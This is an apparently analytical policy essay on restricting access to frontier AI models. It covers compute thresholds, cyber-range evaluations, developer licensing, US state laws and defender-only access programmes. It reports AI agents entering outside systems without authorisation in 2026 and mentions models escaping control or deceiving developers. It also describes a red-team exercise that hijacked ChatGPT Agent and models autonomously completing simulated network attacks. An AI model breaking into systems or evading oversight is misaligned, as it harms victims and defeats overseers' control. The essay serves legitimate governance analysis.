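The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. The paper also describes several ways a model can become more dangerous without coming closer to the threshold. Users can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one. Developers can train a small model on a large one's output, which is called distillation. They can also train an existing model further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

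AISI's results support her first point. Its testers let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack and found that they got further with larger token budgets. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Its training compute did not change during an attempt, so a regulator who looked only at that number could not tell a quick query from a long attack that used many tokens.

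Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk and would not use it to decide what safeguards a model needs. They recommend it as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it in advance and outsiders can check it against the chips and money that a training run takes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to how much harm will result. The paper warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, and it praises the American order and the AI Act for using their thresholds mainly as filters.

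Later work has mostly tried to improve compute thresholds as a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that they work imperfectly, examines how developers could get around them, and proposes legal remedies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that experts meet regularly to revise the thresholds, and notes that the European Commission can already change the EU threshold by delegated act, without a full vote in Parliament.

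Hooker's criticism is a decisive objection to refusing someone a model because of its FLOP count alone. It is a weaker objection to using the count as a filter for deciding which models to evaluate. If the filter stops a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation. The filter may also let a dangerous model through unexamined, an error that becomes more common every year as efficiency improves. The AI Act allows for both errors by letting a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and letting the Commission designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities. These two provisions make the threshold a reasonable starting point, though on its own it would be a poor and worsening proxy for risk.

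### What the model can do

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says that the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", which is more direct if someone can measure them. The leading developers have written their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two for hacking. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

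Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Both definitions describe the harm much more directly than a FLOP count does, but they take more judgement to apply. Honest testers can disagree about what "significantly" means, and they cannot run the experiment that would settle it.

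Hacking is easier to test, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. AISI has built several of these simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. The first to become well known, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed attempt got. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

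Zero Energy, which AISI described on 1 December 2026, is much harder. It imitates the network of a research company, with separate parts for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. The models started without login details and had to obtain a form of the administrator's password that would give them control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models found routes.

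| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
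| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for Mythos Preview come from two versions of what Anthropic treated as one model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that capability can jump without a new release, so a grade may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed. Small samples also make the results uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The ranking can also depend on the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on isolated expert tasks, 71.4% against 68.6%, but at that point had finished The Last Ones only twice in ten attempts.

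The Astra results leave less room for doubt about the models' skill. They are also alarming because success was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the range was easier to break into than a well-run company in several ways. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a main Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a set-up error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to earn. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security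 Centre as saying that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. This is the right way to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but it is a much less informative test of what a member of the public could do with the version on sale. The results therefore support strict limits on who may use Astra without safeguards, but they are weak evidence for denying anyone the safeguarded version.

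### Who measures

Developers still do most of the assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anderljung and Hazell think developers are well placed to do this, since they have the models before anyone else does, but warn that no assessment will foresee every use. Developers also benefit from finding a model safe, because they can sell it sooner and spend less on protecting it. A finding of danger is more believable because it usually loses the company sales, but it can also serve the company's interests. A reputation for building something too powerful to release is good advertising, and it can give the company an excuse to serve only the customers it likes.

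Outside testers correct some of this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that had seemed useless to an attacker, combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and took control in about half of its attempts. In December 2026, results from the UK's AISI supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI saw both models form hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

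CAISI and AISI test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline, and a tester who wants a version without safeguards needs the developer to supply one. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Independent testers can also be wrong. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

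It seems reasonable to let a developer assess its own model when the result is temporary caution. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview without waiting for a regulator, and waiting could have caused harm. Self-assessment is much harder to defend when a developer clears its model for release, because other people bear the risk of a mistake. It is also hard to defend as the basis for a lasting exclusion, because the people excluded cannot check the claim used to exclude them.

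### Unequal effects of a neutral threshold

Very few organisations can afford to train a model that exceeds these thresholds. Suppose a chip that could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. A law that relies only on a compute threshold therefore applies in practice to a handful of rich companies and not to universities. The California report counts this as a benefit, because thresholds spare smaller developers the burden of compliance and let regulators concentrate on a few companies. The rich companies have little reason to complain while the models that cost the most to train are also the most dangerous, but they will have more as efficiency improves, since a smaller rival will be able to build an equally dangerous model without the same duties.

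Capability tests can be uneven in a different way, because they may not cover every developer's models. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models. If a government restricted every model that had solved the range, it would restrict those of a company that had agreed to testing and miss equally capable models whose developers had refused, which would discourage other developers from volunteering. A rule that relies on test results therefore has to make the tests compulsory or also restrict untested models of similar size.

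A newcomer has the strongest complaint if the rule exempts models that already exist. Suppose a government bans the release of models above a certain capability from next January but lets companies keep selling the ones they have. Only a newcomer with an equally capable model would be kept out of the market. The danger of the model cannot justify this, because a model's release date does not affect how dangerous it is. The government would need some other reason to trust the established companies, such as better security or a record of handling dangerous models well, and it would have to let the newcomer show that it can match them.

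## The fitness of the developer

A developer's *fitness* is the competence, security and record that make it safe to entrust with a dangerous activity. A competent developer has staff who can test a model, notice when it behaves dangerously and stop it. A secure developer protects the model's parameters, and the methods that produced them, from thieves and disloyal employees. The record covers what the developer did with earlier models, including what it did after something went wrong. Good security or a history of handling dangerous models responsibly gives others a reason to trust a developer, which a newcomer may not yet be able to offer.

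Size, wealth and reputation are easier to see than fitness, so people often judge developers by them instead. A rich company can afford good security but may have spent the money on chips. Reputation depends only on what other people believe about a company's record, so a company that conceals its accidents can have a very good reputation.

In steps, the argument for restricting access on this ground is:

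1. Training or deploying some models can gravely harm people who have no part in it.
2. How likely that harm is depends partly on who does the training and deploying.
3. A regulator can tell fit developers from unfit ones beforehand, accurately enough to act on it.
4. Keeping unfit developers out until they improve prevents more harm than it costs.

### Pilots, reactors and pathogens

Governments already act on this argument in other industries. An airline pilot has to show an examiner that she can land with a failed engine. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), American nuclear plants must hold an operating licence for each site, undergo continuous inspections, obtain security clearances for staff and train operators intensively.

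Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are the closest comparison. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites the US Federal Select Agent Program. Most people who possess, use or transfer the listed agents must register with the government, follow handling rules, go through security risk assessments and admit inspectors. The rules apply even at the research stage, which makes sense because a stolen sample can multiply outside the laboratory, much as a stolen model can.

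Restricting an unfit developer is like grounding a bad pilot, which few people would call discrimination. Landing skill affects passengers' safety, and a pilot who fails can practise and return to flying, just as an unfit developer can improve.

The comparison is weakest at the third premise. The examiner knows what a good landing looks like, whereas Anderljung and colleagues admitted in 2023 that safety standards for frontier models were "nascent" and lacked a robust set of tests. Testing has improved since then, but AISI's cyber ranges measure how powerful a model is, not how carefully its maker handles it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks the difficulty of verification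 makes enforcement fundamentally different from that of earlier controls on dual-use technology. An inspector can count the vials in a freezer to see if any are missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

A regulator can judge some parts of a developer's fitness without a standard for the whole. Computer security is an established profession with its own tests, so a regulator could reasonably refuse a developer a licence if hired hackers managed to steal its model's parameters. Refusing a licence on the grounds that the developer's "safety culture" seemed poor would be much harder to defend, because two honest inspectors could disagree about that and the applicant would not know what to change.

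### What a licence would involve

Anderljung and colleagues consider licences at two stages, deployment and development. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, in that the developer could train a model but would need permission to release it widely. They think this may not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, because theft and internal use pose risks before release. A development licence would cover that earlier period. At either stage, the government could license the activity, such as a training run, or the company itself.

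To get a development licence, an applicant might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of incidents and assesses the risks before each new training run. To get a deployment licence, it would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which is how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. It would also have to let outside experts examine the model, match its safeguards to the risk they found, and keep monitoring the model after release. These deployment requirements mix the fitness of the developer with the danger of the model, so a regulator who refuses a licence should say which was the reason. A fit company whose model is unsafe can build another, but a company that is unfit should perhaps not have been training models in the first place.

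The paper leaves open which agency would judge developers, but warns that a regulator without enough expertise may end up serving the companies it regulates. A proposal in Lawfare would give the task to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as a working example. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a different plan by Ball, in which the government would license private bodies that set standards in a kind of marketplace. A newcomer would need the right of appeal even more before a body its competitors help run than before a government agency.

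Developers could lose their licences, as European banks can. Anderljung and colleagues would exclude a developer from the market only for extreme conduct. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage by ignoring the standards, and disregards explicit instructions from the regulator. For lesser failures they suggest fines and public naming. They would require licences only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. Evidence of possible large-scale harm is much easier to provide now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking.

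Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, would reverse the burden of proof, so that the law presumed a high-risk model unlawful until its developer showed that it was not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they argue that rules which apply only after harm has occurred have left vulnerable people with little recourse. The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe, because that uncertainty ordinarily favours the developer but would count against it under their proposal. Without an agreed standard, however, the developer cannot know how much proof is enough, and a hostile official can reject any evidence it offers.

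The United States may already have something like a licensing system with no published standard. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the practice is arbitrary, because developers cannot meet criteria that nobody has published.

### Laws that stop short of a licence

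California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training and outside audits, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 California enacted the much milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first of its two tiers covers every "frontier developer", defined as anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Their transparency reports can be short, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

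The second tier covers "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

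The second tier of New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Before Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to an amendment replacing that test with California's revenue threshold (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

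Illinois copied most of this in SB 315 and added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether each large frontier developer is complying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and notes that neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois acted. California had planned to require them from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature then dropped the requirement.

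None of these laws requires a developer to prove its fitness before it trains or sells a model. They impose unequal duties, and the large companies are the ones with grounds to complain about that. The audits do not establish fitness either. California asks developers to explain their own approach to safety and prescribes no particular standard. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed the developer's own framework, a developer that promised very little will pass.

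### Testing the $500 million line

The revenue threshold is practical because a company knows by January whether it is above it, and outsiders can often check. California's law requires its Department of Technology to consider these qualities when it recommends changes to the definitions each year, and to ensure that "large" still refers to "well-resourced" developers. The threshold is therefore meant to identify developers that can afford to meet the duties, rather than those that are dangerous. The legislature noted that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future.

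Bargaining did much to determine the $500 million figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents. New York and Illinois then adopted the same figure.

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and sells nothing would not be "large" in any of the three states, because investment is not revenue. It would need no safety framework or Illinois audit, even if it trained a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $420 million at the price used earlier ($140 million for 10²⁶). If it kept the model for its own use, it would not have to publish California's short report either, since only a release triggers that duty. If it began selling and earned $5 billion in its first year,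 it would remain outside the second tier until the following January.

Two other cases test the line. A second laboratory uses more efficient methods to train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $14 million. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue trains a small model to forecast its stock. The table shows which developers each of four possible rules would cover. The last rule uses a threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as an example, $1 billion of annual spending on research and development of general-purpose AI.

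| Rule | Rich laboratory, no revenue | Cheap dangerous model | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same, plus a model above 10²⁶ FLOP (the state laws' second tier) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Over $100 million spent on training frontier models (New York's original line) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Over $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

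The state laws avoid burdening the retailer because they consider training compute as well as revenue. But they miss the rich laboratory, which could easily pay for an audit despite its low revenue, so revenue fails here even as a measure of resources. New York's original threshold would have covered the laboratory. This error will probably matter more as more developers pass the compute threshold, because revenue will then more often determine which of them face the fuller duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

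None of the four rules covers a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made this objection to SB 53. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with far fewer resources than its American rivals, and argued that the law should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. The objection is correct, even though the groups' members include large companies that would benefit from sharing the burden. A state that wants to cover the second laboratory has to test what that laboratory's model can do.

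### Regulating the firm and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless think the law should start from the developer. They point out that some risks do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government then steals, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is alarming alone. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains such information.

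Some advocates of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare the developers to banks. American law regulates drugs one by one because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whatever its maker does, but it supervises banks as institutions because a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers change their models all the time, so a law that applies to each new model has to define when an altered model counts as new. A law that applies to the company can instead have it report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found.

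They also argue that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. A spending threshold avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer finds. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious.

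This argument strongly supports inspecting large developers but does not yet justify refusing anyone permission to develop AI. High spending shows that a company may be doing something dangerous, but not how well the company does it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what should follow, from disclosure to something like nuclear licensing. They also admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. A law that covers only the biggest spenders would have to leave the second laboratory to other rules.

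### Do licences protect incumbents?

Established companies can use licensing to keep out competitors. If a yearly audit costs $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 0.4% of its revenue, while one with $10 million pays 20%. Incumbents may also shape the standard, which economists call regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour licensing in some circumstances, concede that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator is competent.

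Some of the evidence gives reason to suspect that AI companies support regulation out of self-interest. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed, so the rule would require little change from them. But a company that benefits from a rule may still be right about the danger, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for licensing, although he had no model to sell.

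So far, the largest companies have had more success in softening the state laws than in using them to keep out newcomers. Industry opposition coincided with weaker duties for these companies. California dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newcomers gained too, because most of the remaining duties do not apply to them. A true licence would carry more risk of keeping newcomers out, because they could not operate without one.

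The first of reformers' three main replies is to impose lighter duties on smaller developers, as the state laws do. This works for paperwork but is dangerous for security, since thieves do not care how much a model's developer earns. The pilot of a small aeroplane takes an easier test than an airline pilot because the aeroplane is less dangerous, but a frontier model is no less dangerous because its developer is small. A small company with such a model should have to meet the same security standard as a large one, and it would be better to subsidise its costs, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, than to exempt it.

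SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it. The cluster would give universities access to chips for research and safety testing, but such access does not make anyone competent or secure.

Shared evaluators are more directly relevant to fitness. If a public body tested every applicant by the same method, a newcomer would not have to build its own testing department or depend on a rival's judgement. But when there are few qualified evaluators, established companies can book them first and pay more, so a licensing law would need to guarantee small applicants a place in the queue and an answer by a set deadline.

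### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without authorisation. If a regulator refuses a newcomer a licence because one of its agents did the same, but keeps licensing these four larger companies after comparable incidents, it is using fitness as a pretext for rewarding size or fame.

The regulator can treat incidents differently according to how much damage the agent did, whether the developer had ignored warnings, how soon it noticed and told the victims, and whether the same thing happened again after it claimed to have fixed the cause. These differences affect how safe the developer is to trust, and they could favour a large company or a small one. The record should also include broken promises. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from safety promises or found ways around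 them in the past two years.

The state laws would make a poor source for such a record. California's SB 53 counts a model's escape from control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that broke into another company's network without physically hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories, however badly its developer had supervised it. An amendment to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

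If a regulator relied on voluntary disclosures, the developers that watched their agents most closely would look the worst. This would recreate the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, giving developers a reason to stop investigating accidents. Reporting therefore has to be compulsory, and hiding an incident should count more heavily against a developer than having one.

A regulator might also hesitate to suspend four companies whose models banks and hospitals use every day. If it can only revoke a whole licence, it will probably never do so to a company of that size, and the conduct standard will bind only companies that few customers depend on. If it licensed activities separately, it could stop a company from running agents with access to outside networks until the company had repaired its controls, while customers continued to use its existing models. It would then have to offer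 the newcomer the same terms.

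## The purpose and need of the user

A developer that is fit to hold a dangerous model still has to decide who else may use it. When the danger is hacking, people who will use the model to protect computers have the best claim, especially those whom a delay would hurt most. To restrict access on this ground, the developer has to judge three things about each applicant. *Purpose* is what the applicant will do with the model. *Need* is what will happen if the applicant doesn't get it. *Trustworthiness* is how far the developer can believe the stated purpose and rely on the applicant to keep the model away from others.

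A user's purpose and need don't show whether the user can be trusted with an advanced AI model. A hospital with outdated computers has a protective purpose and great need for the model, but if its staff share passwords, a thief could soon be using its account. A bank may be trustworthy but have little need for the model because it already employs two hundred security specialists. A criminal can also copy the hospital's application word for word, so an application alone doesn't establish the applicant's purpose or need.

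The argument for restricting access on this ground runs:

1. The same capability can protect or attack, depending on who uses it.
2. A developer can identify people who will use it to protect, accurately enough that few attackers get in.
3. If defenders have the capability before attackers do, they can prevent harm that they could not otherwise prevent.
4. When a developer cannot admit every defender at once, it should begin with those whose admission prevents the most harm.

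The fourth premise requires an estimate of how much harm access would prevent at each organisation, as well as a list of important organisations. Suppose a cloud company serves 100 million people, and access to the model would cut its yearly chance of a serious breach from 2% to 1%. Access would then spare an expected one million people a breach each year. A hospital serves 200,000 patients, and access would cut its yearly chance from 20% to 5%, sparing an expected 30,000. The hospital's risk falls much further, but the developer does more good by starting with the cloud company, unless a breach harms a patient at least 33 times as much as a cloud customer. If nobody at the hospital can operate the model, its risk might fall only from 20% to 19%, and access would spare an expected 2,000 people.

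### Widening the gap between defenders and attackers

"Differential access" has a narrower meaning than unequal access in general. Ee and Kraprayoon explain in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that they coined the term in a 2025 report for a strategy of shaping access to widen the gap between defenders and attackers. A rule that reserved chips for one country's companies would not qualify unless it had that effect. Keeping a model from everyone who might misuse it would not be enough either, because attackers may steal a model or build their own, and defenders denied similar tools will then be unprepared.

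The framework in the 2025 report offers developers three approaches. *Promote Access* is for low-risk capabilities, which the developer makes widely available and helps defenders adopt, for instance with grants. Under *Manage Access*, the developer checks identities and gives different groups different capabilities. *Deny by Default* is for the most dangerous systems, such as one that would give a criminal gang the skills of a national intelligence service. Even then, a few carefully vetted defenders should benefit, perhaps by having the developer test their networks without giving them access to the model.

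A developer chooses between these approaches by looking at the model's capability, the defenders available and the goal. The framework uses AISI's capability scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (an expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of hacking task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer should judge defenders by their *criticality* (how much depends on them) and their *maturity* (how secure they are and how well they could use the model). The goal should be specific enough to narrow the choice of defenders. For example, "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates, but "finding flaws before release" narrows them to the people who write the code.

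Operating system makers score high on both criticality and maturity, and the framework calls them keystone defenders. Many water and power companies are critical but immature. Independent security researchers are usually mature but less critical, though one researcher can fix a flaw for millions of users. The framework gives researchers lower priority than the other two groups. It also recommends giving advanced capabilities only to defenders that meet a basic security standard, so a water company may not qualify despite its high priority. To address this, the framework recommends working through the vendors that already protect such companies.

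One of the framework's four example schemes was designed for independent researchers. They often need a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a small program showing that a flaw can really be used to break in, because it tells a defender which of a hundred flaws to fix first. A criminal could put the same program into malware. The scheme deals with this in four steps:

1. The developer runs a classifier on all requests and blocks those for exploits by default.
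2. A researcher proves her identity and standing, for example through a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
3. The developer unlocks exploit requests for her account, and she authenticates herself again whenever she uses them.
4. The developer logs her activity in more detail than other users' and cuts her off if somebody seems to have stolen the account.

OpenAI published an example of the first step. A user asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default version refused but offered to write a scanner to find vulnerable copies. It could also direct the user to OpenAI's vetting programme.

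### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programme

Another of the four proposed schemes was a small coalition of keystone defenders, with Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the candidates. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that all three became launch partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic chooses partners whose code very many people depend on, and each partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. The partner can then use the model to scan its own code.

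Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April 2026 to about 200 in June. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* relays a Financial Times report that they included Samsung, NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was still adding critical-infrastructure organisations in August, in collaboration with the US government.

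These numbers are far below the need Anthropic described in June, when it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Two hundred is at most 0.1% of that. Anthropic cannot hand-pick that many partners, so it has expanded a second route, the Cyber Verification Program, to which defenders apply.

Verification is for people whose legitimate work the safeguards block, such as those who carry out *penetration tests*, simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised. Nobody needs it to have Claude review code or fix known problems. The programme now has three access tiers, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use Anthropic's programming interface or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while individuals can apply only for the Defense tier. Applicants submit details for verification,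 describe their security work and attest to the security controls that their tier requires. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud from 30 November.

Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes a similar programme for life scientists, which Anthropic announced at the same time as Mythos 5.1. Purpose can justify admitting a vaccine researcher just as it justifies admitting a penetration tester. A head start helps less in biology, because nobody can protect people against a new toxin the way they can patch software.

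### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, with $10 million in grants for using its models, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, Gates Its Most Capable Security Model* (2026). The company describes the scheme as based on identity and trust. It is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works, and its Red tier is for advanced testing and research into new flaws. The table shows what OpenAI gave each group at the end of November 2026.

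| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
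| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Users need a higher tier to access more capable models, as the 2025 framework recommends. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally. A purchase does not guarantee approval. Approved users may only work on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass access on to customers. OpenAI's description of the tiers does not give the number of people or organisations in either, so outsiders cannot compare the programme's growth with Glasswing's. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call OpenAI's programme less restrictive than Glasswing because it has admitted independent professionals as well as companies.

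Anthropic and OpenAI both ask about users' purposes and put a lot of effort into checking their trustworthiness, but neither clearly asks whether they need the model. For Glasswing, Anthropic considers how many people an attack on an organisation would hurt, while OpenAI considers how much good the applicant could do for others. An organisation can score high on both measures and already have excellent defences, in which case the model would make little difference.

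### How long the head start lasts

Defenders gain from early access only until attackers have something similar. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are mostly shorter. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag at about eight months, and the research organisation Epoch AI puts it at about four. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for two Chinese models is the most relevant, because it concerns hacking. If that interval also held for Mythos Preview, the head start that began on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November.

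Finding flaws takes up little of this time. With Mythos Preview, one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which the firm thinks would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. According to Anthropic, some of the early participants together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. These flaws had been confirmed, but not necessarily repaired. Anthropic was promoting its product when it published the figure, but even a fraction of that number would be a great deal of work.

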